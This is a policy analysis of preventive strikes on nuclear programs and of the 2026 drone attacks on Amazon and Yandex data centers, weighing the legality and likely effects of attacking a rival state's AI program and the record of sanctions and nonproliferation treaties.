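Only two of the attacks up to 2012 took place in peacetime, and Israel made both. In June 1981 its air force destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not respond by going to war with Israel. France refused to continue helping the nuclear program. American officials later treated the raid as a model, and Dick Cheney, defense secretary during the 1991 war with Iraq, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the coalition's job easier.

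Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had no nuclear weapons program before Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor and started a covert one after it. The raid forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route, and the new program was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb. In a Belfer Center brief, she argues that Iraq had wanted the reactor for know-how and did not intend to use it to produce plutonium for weapons. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, Saddam Hussein increased the number of scientists and the amount of money committed to the program tenfold.

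The Osirak raid made Iraq more determined to build a bomb, but it also removed the country's easiest source of nuclear experience. The common claim that the raid sped up Iraq's bomb is too simple, because Iraq had no weapons program at the time to speed up. Defenders of the raid can still argue that Saddam would have sought a bomb sooner or later, and would have found it easier with a working reactor and French help. Nobody can settle whether they are right. But the raid clearly did not end the danger, and Israel and its allies knew little about the weapons program that followed.

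The second strike looks better for the attacker. In September 2007 Israel bombed al-Kibar, a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet started up. President George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request for the United States to bomb it, because he expected a severe backlash to attacking a sovereign country without warning. But few leaders objected to Israel's strike, and Syria did not retaliate. Syria bulldozed the site instead of rebuilding, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, which made it easier for Syria not to respond.

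Braut-Hegghammer hypothesizes that a state's response to a strike depends on how far it has mastered nuclear technology, which would account for the difference. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A state partway to mastering the technology could go either way, since a strike raises its costs but also gives it a reason to want a deterrent. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and may speed up. Al-Kibar was a single building that depended on a foreign supplier, so it belongs with the cases where a strike is most likely to stop a program.

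### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran removed roughly 1,000 of about 9,000 machines around the start of 2010 and soon replaced them. Officials in the Obama administration reportedly thought the whole sabotage campaign had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, while skeptics pointed out that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing.

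The Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program did not lead to war. Iran invested in its own cyber forces, and American prosecutors later charged Iranians with cyberattacks on American banks. The absence of war is encouraging for Hendrycks and colleagues, who hope governments can rely on covert sabotage. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, the damage was modest, and the operation depended on secrecy that it eventually lost.

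### Iran in 2025 and 2026

*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) forecast that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. Israel did attack in 2025, but only after the two countries had exchanged direct strikes in 2024. Fuhrmann and Kreps also expected an attack to achieve little, because Iran had spread its program over many sites, might have secret ones, and had the skilled people to rebuild fairly quickly.

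Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear program over 12 days in June 2025. President Trump said the sites were "totally destroyed" and that Iran would never rebuild them, and Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Israel had ruined the program (Fortune, 2025). A leaked assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed the program by a few months.

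Later American estimates were somewhat longer. According to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme* (2026), analysts believed before the strikes that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterward in nine months to a year. By these estimates, the strikes added three to nine months. The figures are breakout times, meaning how long Iran would need once it decided to build a bomb, and do not predict when it would have one.

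The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, broadly agrees with Washington about the buildings but disagrees about what is left. Its findings are reported in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

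| Subject | American officials | IAEA, October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants | "Totally destroyed" (Trump, June 2025) | Iran has let nobody inspect the bombed plants, or another plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025 |
| Enriched uranium | Iran can no longer develop a weapon (envoy Steve Witkoff, June 2025) | Inspectors cannot locate or check 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 percent, or 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels |
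| Rebuilding | Iran has made no effort to restore enrichment (intelligence director Tulsi Gabbard, early 2026) | Inspectors have seen no repair or reconstruction at the damaged sites since June 2025, but cannot rule out diversion of material |

Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent matters most, because it is a short technical step from weapons-grade, which is about 90 percent. By the IAEA's measure, it would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The attackers destroyed the machines that enriched the uranium but lost track of the uranium itself. In February the agency and Western governments believed that most of it was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

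Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. In the quarter before the IAEA's November meeting, they saw only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of stonewalling and said there was no technical barrier to a visit. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, answered on November 29 that inspectors could not return until the agency condemned the attacks (*Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, in the newsletter Savage Minds). Tehran also says that inspections during a war would help its enemies choose targets.

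That complaint is self-serving, but it has some basis. Military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and in November 2026 the United States was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Coe and Vaynman argued that monitoring can make the inspected state easier to attack. Because of the strikes, Iran now treats monitoring and attack as inseparable.

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, they could see little of what was happening at its bombed enrichment sites. On February 27, Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that satellites had picked up regular work there and that inspectors could not determine its purpose. The attack began the next day. In October, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that his agency had identified no attempt to repair or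 rebuild the sites since June 2025, a period that includes the February work.

There is no evidence that the satellite pictures caused the war. According to Fortune (2026), the administration gave differing reasons for it. One was the need to set back Iran's nuclear program, a preventive motive, and another was the need to forestall an Iranian missile attack, a preemptive one. Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a third reason, that Israel was about to strike and Iran would then have retaliated against the United States.

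The second war did far more harm than the first and did not measurably delay Iran's nuclear program. Its opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil, and caused a global energy crisis. Iranian state television described a strike on Dimona, the Israeli town with a nuclear facility, as retaliation for an attack on Natanz, according to The Express Tribune. The fighting paused with a truce on April 7, but in May a drone damaged an electrical installation at a nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, according to the IAEA (2026). American intelligence estimated in May that Iran still needed nine months to a year to build a bomb, the same as the previous summer, though most of the targets in 2026 were conventional forces.

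That unchanged estimate also supports those who favored the June 2025 strikes, because it should have fallen over the following ten months if Iran had been rebuilding steadily. Iran has not recovered its known enrichment plants, so Fuhrmann and Kreps have so far been wrong to expect quick reconstruction. Braut-Hegghammer's worry that a strike would accelerate an advanced program has not visibly come true either. But Iran has been under constant threat of further bombing, and nobody can now detect a secret effort. Iraq's covert program of the 1980s also looked like inactivity from outside.

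### China, 1963 and 1964

The closest precedent for an American attack on a Chinese AI program is the attack on China's nuclear program that the Kennedy administration considered but never carried out. In the early 1960s the administration expected China to become the world's fifth nuclear power, and Kennedy feared that China's form of government and ideological fervor would make it reckless with a bomb. Fuhrmann writes that Kennedy's officials discussed sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland and striking the nuclear facilities with tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would cooperate in stopping China, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

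Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided in September 1964 against an unprovoked, unilateral attack on China's nuclear program, and China tested its first bomb the following month. Fuhrmann attributes the restraint partly to the expected military consequences. State Department planners also thought that an attack would delay China by only a few years, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much because the United States was so far ahead.

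American intelligence on China's program was also poor. Analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a strike on the plants they thought mattered most might have missed the one that enriched the uranium. Less than eight years after China tested the bomb, President Nixon visited Beijing, and the two governments began to cooperate against the Soviet Union.

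Restraint turned out well in this case, but that does not prove it is always wise. Johnson's advisers could accept a Chinese bomb because they expected to keep a large lead, and a president who thought a rival's AGI would erase America's lead could not reason the same way. The case does show that a frightening forecast about a rival's character can be wrong. It also illustrates Powell's point about deterrence, since living with a Chinese bomb meant paying to deter China for decades, which Washington judged would cost less than a war.

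The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities during a border crisis in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but did not attack.

### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The two main exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council and self-defense, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs." Lawyers who extend this right to preemptive attacks usually cite the standard that the American secretary of state Daniel Webster set out after British forces destroyed the steamboat *Caroline* in 1837. He required that the need for force be instant and overwhelming and leave no time for deliberation. A program that might produce a weapon in a few years does not meet this standard.

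Israel claimed self-defense after bombing Osirak. The Security Council unanimously rejected the claim in Resolution 487, which condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter, called on Israel not to repeat it, and recognized Iraq's right to redress. The Council also called the raid a serious threat to the IAEA's safeguards system, since Osirak had been under IAEA inspection, but it imposed no sanctions.

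Reactions have softened since then. Few leaders condemned the attack on Syria in 2007. When the Security Council met on Iran in October 2026, it discussed Iran's failure to comply with inspections, and Iran's deputy ambassador denounced the Council for its silence about the American and Israeli attacks, according to Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* (2026). The rule against such attacks has not changed, but powerful states now face weaker consequences for breaking it.

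An attack on an AI program would have an even weaker legal basis, because training a model is not an armed attack and no treaty forbids it. The Security Council could authorize force, but the United States and China can each veto that. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) specially protects nuclear power plants but does not mention data centers, and neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the protocol.

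### How an AI program differs as a target

Israel's strikes on the Iraqi and Syrian reactors succeeded because each country had one site that mattered. Attackers have deliberately chosen such targets and have usually planned but not carried out strikes on harder ones, so past results overstate what a typical strike would achieve. By Mazarr's count, the American and Chinese AI programs each have hundreds of targets, far more than even Iran's nuclear program. The closest AI equivalent to Norway's heavy-water plant is advanced chip manufacturing, which relies on a few firms. Attacking it would slow a rival only gradually, because the rival would still have the chips it already owned.

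An AI program is also easier to rebuild than a nuclear one. A state that loses a data center can move the work to others by displacing what they were running, while a state that loses a centrifuge plant must make specialized machines that few suppliers will sell. The United States and China are also constantly building more data centers, though China would have more trouble replacing the chips. Even so, the June 2025 strikes added three to nine months to Iran's breakout time, and a similar delay to an AI program would be about as long as the American lead that Wildeford and Delaney estimated.

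Iraq's scientists survived the Osirak raid, and their knowledge became the basis of the covert program. Attackers have targeted Iraqi and Iranian scientists as well as buildings, but an AI program has far more people with the relevant skills, and many work for private companies. Model weights, an AI program's most valuable product, are also easier to save than nuclear material. Iran apparently kept 440 kg of uranium through two bombing campaigns, and weights fit on storage devices that a person can carry. But bombing does more harm to an AI program in one respect, because a trained model needs chips every time it runs, while a finished nuclear weapon no longer needs the plant that made its fuel. Destroying computing power therefore limits what a rival can do with the models it already has.

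Bombing AI data centers could also have an effect like the loss of inspectors in Iran. No international agency inspects AI labs, but outsiders learn a lot because companies publish research, sell access to their models and, especially in China, release model weights. A government whose data centers had just been bombed would probably stop much of this. The attacker would then have to judge the next danger with less information than it had before the first strike.

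Nuclear retaliation is the largest difference, and the one with the least historical evidence. Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2026 fired missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona or the town beside it, and Israel did not respond with nuclear weapons. Both attackers were already at war with Israel, and the Iraqi missiles missed by a wide margin. No state is known to have bombed, in peacetime, the nuclear program of a country that could respond with nuclear weapons. American officials considered doing so in the 1950s and Soviet officials in 1969, but neither government went ahead.

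## Attacks on data centers in the wars of 2026

Attacks on nuclear programs show how governments behave after a strike, but they show little about how well a data center withstands one. Two wars in 2026 provided some evidence on this. In March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three that belong to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine. Both attacks came during wars that had already begun, and neither attacker said it was trying to slow an AI program.

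### Amazon in the Gulf

On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian forces crashed Shahed 136 drones into two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A nearby drone strike apparently damaged a third, in Bahrain. Amazon first said that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire. On March 2 it said on its status page that drone strikes had caused structural damage, power loss and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

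Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon told customers to expect a "prolonged" recovery and urged them to move their work to its data centers in other regions. People in the UAE lost access to banking and food delivery apps, and service there was still disrupted on March 11. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Amazon concluded in September, six months after the strikes, that it could not restore the data and resources that customers had kept only at two of the damaged facilities. Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies.

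Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the data centers to identify their role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. That is a strange reason, since destroying a server is a poor way to learn what it held. Iran was clearer later, when it accused American technology companies of helping to pick targets for assassination and, on March 11, threatened 29 of their offices and data centers in the region, according to Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* (2026). Iran was objecting to the use of American AI in the current war, and did not claim to be stopping a future model.

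It is unclear whether the strikes had any military effect. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, found no public information that would settle the question. Amazon blamed drones, and nobody has published proof that the sites served any armed force, so TechRadar's report that Iranian missiles knocked American military systems offline does not fit the better evidence.

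### Yandex in Russia

Russia attacked Ukrainian data centers first. In September it hit at least six of them, along with telephone and internet networks, and a strike on September 23 cut off fixed internet service to about 100,000 households in the Kyiv region, according to Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex* (2026).

Ukraine answered with three strikes on Yandex data centers in four days. Help Net Security's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers* (2026) gives the dates from Yandex's statements. The data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, stopped operating after an attack on the night of October 7 to 8. The one in Kaluga lost part of its equipment on October 9, and the one in Vladimir went offline on October 11. The Ukrainian manufacturer Firepoint said its FP-1 one-way drones had hit the Kaluga site.

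Russia's Defense Ministry said it shot down 479 drones over 16 regions on the night of the Vladimir strike, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. An attacker that can launch that many drones can lose nearly all of them and still put a data center out of action. The Vladimir strike also knocked out two substations that supply 5,000 residents, and the authorities evacuated people living nearby. MAIM's advice to build data centers far from cities is meant to prevent this kind of harm.

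More than 80 of Yandex's cloud services failed or faltered, including the one customers use to access its language model, YandexGPT. According to *Data centre warfare* (2026) by DIESL, a research group led by Vili Lehdonvirta of Aalto University and Oxford, the disruption affected taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors, and spread to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and other neighbors. The owner of a small dating app, quoted in *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026), could not restore the app elsewhere because its backup was also in Yandex's cloud.

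Yandex arranged for customers to move to other Russian cloud companies, and on October 29, three weeks after the first strike, it said that the key functions of all its services were available again, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026) reported that the company withdrew its financial forecast for the year on the same day. But the Russian newspaper Kommersant estimated that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months, and some capacity may never return.

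Russia's exposure was partly its own doing. Ukraine moved its most important government systems to American cloud providers in the first months of the 2022 invasion. Russia required companies to keep Russians' personal data inside the country, and Western sanctions made foreign services hard to use, so much of its computing ended up with Yandex and a few other firms. When Russia began attacking data centers, it was therefore more vulnerable to such attacks than Ukraine was. A government planning to bomb a rival's data centers should first assess how vulnerable its own are.

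### Was Yandex an AI target?

On the surface, Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers look much like an attack on an AI program. The data centers housed all three supercomputers that Yandex uses to develop its AI models, two in Sasovo and one in Vladimir. Russia is also a nuclear power, and the drones struck deep inside its territory.

President Volodymyr Zelensky described the strikes as a response "in mirror-like fashion" to Russian attacks. Kyiv also said it wanted to hit infrastructure that earns money for the war and make Russia spend resources on repairs, according to Vesti.bg's *Украински дронове парализираха „руския Google“* (2026), which cites the BBC. An official familiar with the operation told Politico that Ukraine wanted to show it could carry out the same kind of attack as Russia. Slowing Russian AI was not among these stated reasons, although Ukrainian planners may have known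 about the supercomputers and welcomed the damage. Russia also had no lead in AI to remove. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia trails the United States and China by as much as three to five years.

Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but this is only weak evidence about how Beijing or Washington would react. Russia had already endured months of strikes on its refineries and ports, and its leaders had no reason to think that losing Yandex's computers would decide the country's future. An American president who believed that China had struck to stop the United States from reaching AGI first would see much more at stake.

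The effect on Russian AI is also uncertain. UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), summarizing an investigation by the outlet T-invariant, says that all three supercomputers are shut down, that cleaning soot out of the servers could take half a year, and that replacing the Nvidia A100 chips will take years. But UA.NEWS is Ukrainian and has an obvious interest in the result, and Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026) noted after the third strike that it was unclear whether the machines in Sasovo were damaged. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations more cautiously expects the strikes to set Russia back further because it cannot easily replace the chips.

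If Martin is right, a strike delays a program for longer when the victim cannot buy new chips. Amazon can order replacements for its Gulf sites on the open market, while Yandex has to get around sanctions. American export controls would likewise prolong the effect of an attack on Chinese data centers. They could also make an attack more tempting, a drawback that advocates of the controls seldom consider.

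AI development may also be the hardest work to move. Russia has about 4.2 gigawatts of data center capacity, but much of it is used for cryptocurrency mining and cannot take over banking or government services. Other cloud companies had room for websites and databases, but Yandex had no fourth supercomputer. A company can train a large model only where it has enough suitable chips, so the three weeks it took to restore a taxi app are a poor guide to how soon Yandex can train its next model.

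Even Ukraine misjudged the damage from its own strikes. Afterward, charts from the internet company Cloudflare showed a sharp drop in automated traffic from Yandex's network, and Zelensky said it had become easier to breathe on social media, suggesting that Ukraine had silenced Russian troll farms. But Ilya Lozovsky, an editor at the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, pointed out that the charts measured things like search engine requests. A government that bombed a rival's AI data centers would also struggle to assess the damage, with much less public data to go on, and might strike again because it could not tell whether the first attack had worked.

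### Third countries

Iran struck the property of an American company in countries that had not attacked Iran. If China wanted to answer an American strike without hitting American soil, it could do the same, since American companies run data centers around the world. The host countries would bear much of the damage for a decision they had no part in. UNIDIR warns that a state trying to cut off an enemy's cloud computing may feel compelled to attack far from the fighting, including in neutral states, and so widen the war.

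Leaders might find retaliation of this kind easier to order because it need not lead to nuclear war. Russia and Ukraine were exchanging strikes on data centers within weeks of the first ones. Days after the strike on Yandex, Ukraine hit a data center belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

### When a data center is a lawful target

The law on how to fight is separate from the law on starting a war, and it binds both sides equally. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* calls this definition universally accepted. Any other object is civilian, and neither side may target it.

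The first condition is fairly easy to meet. A data center that runs targeting software or stores intelligence meets it, while one that holds a park service's personnel files does not. The second is stricter because a speculative or merely possible advantage is not enough. Both conditions apply to the building, not its owner, so Amazon's large cloud contract with the Pentagon does not make every Amazon data center a target. Kyiv's argument about revenue has the same problem. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*, which examines Ukraine's strikes on a Russian online retailer's warehouses, warns against treating a whole company as a military objective because of its economic weight.

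An attacker also has to know what a building is used for before striking it. Under the prevailing view, a commander in doubt must presume that an object is civilian. Iran said its attack was meant to find out whether a data center had a military role, and under this view that purpose cannot make an attack lawful.

According to Just Security, a data center does not become a lawful target merely because it once trained a model that an army now uses. The site must be in military use at the time of the strike, or its military use must be planned. A government that bombed a commercial data center because the next model might lead to AGI, and AGI might give its rival a decisive weapon, would be relying on the kind of hypothetical advantage that the law excludes. It would have a better case if the rival's army was already using the site.

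Many data centers serve soldiers and civilians at once. Once a building meets the test, the whole of it becomes a lawful target, but the attack must still be proportionate, meaning that the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Lawyers disagree about what to count:

- The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a single military objective, so damage to the civilian servers inside it does not weigh against the attack.
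- The International Committee of the Red Cross counts those servers as civilian harm. On this view an attacker must also use a narrower method where one is feasible, such as a cyber operation against the military's part of the system.

Under both views, injuries and deaths from lost services count if the attacker could foresee them, but inconvenience does not. A Dubai resident's inability to check a bank balance would therefore not count, while harm to a diabetic whose glucose monitor failed might.

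Experts have been more willing to judge the legality of the Ukrainian strikes than of the Iranian ones. Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes* reports that Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, told Politico that attacks like Ukraine's on Yandex probably break the law. Just Security concluded that there was not enough public evidence to say definitively whether Iran's strikes on Amazon were lawful, but that they were unlawful if the sites had no military use and were not about to have any.

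Governments that put military work in commercial data centers must also take feasible steps to protect their own civilians, for example by keeping military computing in separate buildings or away from health and banking data. The United States generally requires its cloud contractors to store government data inside the country or on military premises. This probably kept sensitive data out of the Gulf, but it makes data centers on American soil more likely to qualify as military objectives.

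### Air defense, dispersal and secrecy

Cloud companies plan for hackers and natural disasters, but UNIDIR notes that they did not design their data centers to withstand military attack. Since the strikes, governments and companies have tried several remedies.

Air defense is the most direct form of protection. Russian operators are reportedly buying anti-drone equipment, and a senior NATO official told Politico that the alliance now considers the vulnerability of data centers in its planning, according to UNIAN's *У цю гру можна грати удвох*. Ukraine hit Yandex even though the Kremlin had already ordered data center operators to prepare for drones.

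Other operators are spreading out or moving their data centers. Yandex says it is shifting to a more distributed infrastructure. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends that governments in general do the same and treat data centers as critical infrastructure. In the UAE, the Stargate campus, originally planned as a ten-square-mile AI site, is reportedly under review after Iran threatened it. The Gulf's cheap energy still attracts investors, but the cost of insuring data centers there has risen.

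France is working on an underground data center, according to Taralej's *Центровете за данни*, and Yandex has removed its data centers from its own maps, though a government with satellites can still find them.

These measures will probably make a repeat of October's strikes harder, but they would help an AI program less than they help a bank. A bank can move its core systems to a foreign cloud provider, as Ukraine's largest bank reportedly did in 2022. A company training a frontier model needs many chips working closely together, and spreading them out makes training slower and more expensive. Iran's drones had only to cross the Gulf to reach the UAE, whereas most American and Chinese data centers are inside their own countries' borders, which gives them some protection, according to the Modern War Institute.

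Whether rivals grow more suspicious depends on how much a measure conceals, as it does under Mazarr's plan. Moving work between companies may be the hardest measure for an outsider to track. Within days of the strikes, Yandex had shifted some of its workloads to other Russian providers, VK Cloud, Selectel and K2Cloud. An inspector measuring the computing at Yandex's declared sites would have seen it fall, but could not have told from those sites alone how much work had stopped and how much had moved.

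## What treaties and sanctions did to weapons programs

Inspectors can track uranium more easily than they can follow Yandex's workloads from company to company, because uranium can't be copied and they can measure its weight and enrichment with the right instruments. Nuclear weapons are therefore a favorable test for treaties and sanctions, and if these tools had failed there, they would have little chance with AI.

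Treaties and sanctions have not failed outright. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and analysts have repeatedly predicted a much faster spread. Miller (2024) calculates in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* that a new nuclear power has appeared only about once every seven years, and that none had appeared for more than 15 years when he wrote. It is hard to work out how much credit treaties and sanctions deserve, because many countries never wanted a bomb.

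### Sanctions and the programs that never started

Most governments that the United States sanctioned for trying to build a bomb kept trying. Miller's 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, covers 22 cases in which Washington imposed sanctions on an existing program, and the program stopped in only three, according to the reviews in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe et al., 2019). The failures included South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

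Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that counts of sanctioned programs miss most of what sanctions achieve. Leaders who expect sanctions to hurt never start a program, so they never appear in the count. The governments that go ahead have little to lose and are the least likely to give in.

The distortion could be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 states consider building a bomb, and 20 of them depend heavily on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters 18 of the 20. The other 12 states start programs, and sanctions stop two of them. A study of only the sanctioned states would report a success rate of 17 percent, although American policy had kept 20 of the 30 from getting a bomb. But the study would report the same rate if the 18 had never wanted a bomb and the threat had made no difference.

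Miller uses timing to tell these two possibilities apart. Washington began to sanction proliferators regularly only in the late 1970s, after Congress had written penalties into law. If the threat of sanctions mattered, dependence on the United States should have started holding countries back at about that time. Miller tested this prediction on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and found support for it. The number of new weapons programs also fits. Nearly a dozen countries started one between 1960 and 1980, and only Iran and Iraq, which depended very little on Washington, did so afterward, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. Iraq's program began after Israel bombed Osirak, which is a problem for supporters of preventive strikes.

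Julia Macdonald, a reviewer in Saunders and colleagues' roundtable, points to another change in the 1970s, when members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to restrict nuclear exports. Fuhrmann, another reviewer, suspects that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 partly reflects the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although Miller found a similar pattern when he accounted for treaty membership. Export restrictions would explain a general decline in new programs, but they do not easily explain why dependence on Washington mattered so much.

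Sanctions sometimes stopped a program already under way, mostly when they came as a surprise. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programs before Congress made the threat of sanctions credible. Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down after facing broader international penalties than they had expected.

China's AI program resembles the 22 cases more than the programs that never began, because it already exists and Beijing has had years to prepare for American pressure. Sanctions are therefore unlikely to persuade China to give it up. But chip controls are meant to deny China an input whether or not Beijing changes its mind, and pressure can slow a program without ending it. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), by the Congressional Research Service, cites evidence that sanctions and other measures slowed Iran's work while it kept enriching uranium and installing centrifuges. Miller's deterrent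 effect is more relevant to countries that have no frontier program yet and rely on American chips.

Miller also concludes that rewards work less well than sanctions, but Coe disagrees. In Coe's view, rewards failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive them whether or not they stopped their weapons programs. An American offer to sell China better chips would have the same weakness if Beijing thought the sales would go ahead anyway.

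### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty change anyone's plans?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons while working toward disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire any, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Argentina called this "the disarmament of the disarmed," according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. Members without nuclear weapons must also accept IAEA inspections. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, only North Korea has left the treaty, and no country has built a bomb while under its inspections.

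This record might show only that countries with no interest in nuclear weapons are happy to renounce them. A companion article, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains why this is hard to settle. Some governments joined because they had no plans for a bomb. Others wanted one but signed under pressure from allies, then found themselves watched by inspectors. In others, a new leader regretted a predecessor's signature. All of them have reason to claim that they joined because they had no plans for a bomb. Of 13 statistical studies, six found that NPT membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

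In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for differences between countries that join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and those that don't. They matched members with nonmembers that had a similar estimated chance of ratifying the treaty in a given year and were similar in other ways. In the matched sample, nonmembers had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in any year, compared with 1.14 percent for members.

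Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure, and a government that wants a bomb will hide the fact. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that only a very strong hidden factor would reverse their result. However, so few countries have sought nuclear weapons that reclassifying one or two secret programs can change a study's findings. CSIS considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's result the most credible statistical answer so far, but thinks the question may have no definite answer because nobody can assign countries to a treaty at random. The treaty probably did reduce proliferation, but it is much less certain that the difference was sixfold.

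### The Iran deal of 2015

The NPT does not forbid members from enriching uranium for reactors, so a country can get close to a bomb without openly breaking the treaty. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran reached with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany in July 2015, was meant to close that gap for Iran.

Iran had nearly 20,000 centrifuges in 2014. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*, the deal let Iran run 5,060 of its oldest type for ten years, all at Natanz, and required it to put more than 13,000 others into monitored storage. For 15 years it could not enrich uranium above 3.67 percent, a level suited to power reactors, or keep more than 300 kg of enriched uranium in gas form. Iran also agreed to redesign a reactor at Arak so that it could not make weapons-grade plutonium.

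Inspectors had daily access to Iran's two main enrichment plants and could get into any other site within 24 days. They also monitored centrifuge production and, under a provision due to last until 2041, every uranium mine and mill (NTI, *Iran Deal Never Expires*, 2018). To build a secret enrichment plant, Iran would therefore have needed secret supplies of both uranium and centrifuges.

Negotiators measured the deal by breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The estimates below come from the Congressional Research Service, including its *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), and the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021).

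| Date | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|
| October 2013, before the deal | 2 to 3 months |
| From January 2016, under the deal | 12 months |
| December 2020, after the American exit | 3 to 4 months |
| March 2022 | As little as one week |
| May 2025 | Probably less than one week |

These figures assume that Iran would use its declared plants, where inspectors would almost certainly have caught it. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service thought Iran would probably use secret plants instead. The 12-month figure therefore applied to the less likely route, and the main protection against secret plants was the monitoring of mines and centrifuge workshops.

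The deal also did not lengthen every stage of building a weapon. In 2015 American intelligence thought Iran would need about a year to turn the uranium into a working bomb, and could do most of that work while still enriching. In 2013, before the deal, a senior American official had estimated that Iran would need up to a year in total. On these estimates, Iran was about a year from a bomb with or without the deal. The deal slowed the production of uranium, which inspectors can measure, but the design of a warhead is easier to hide.

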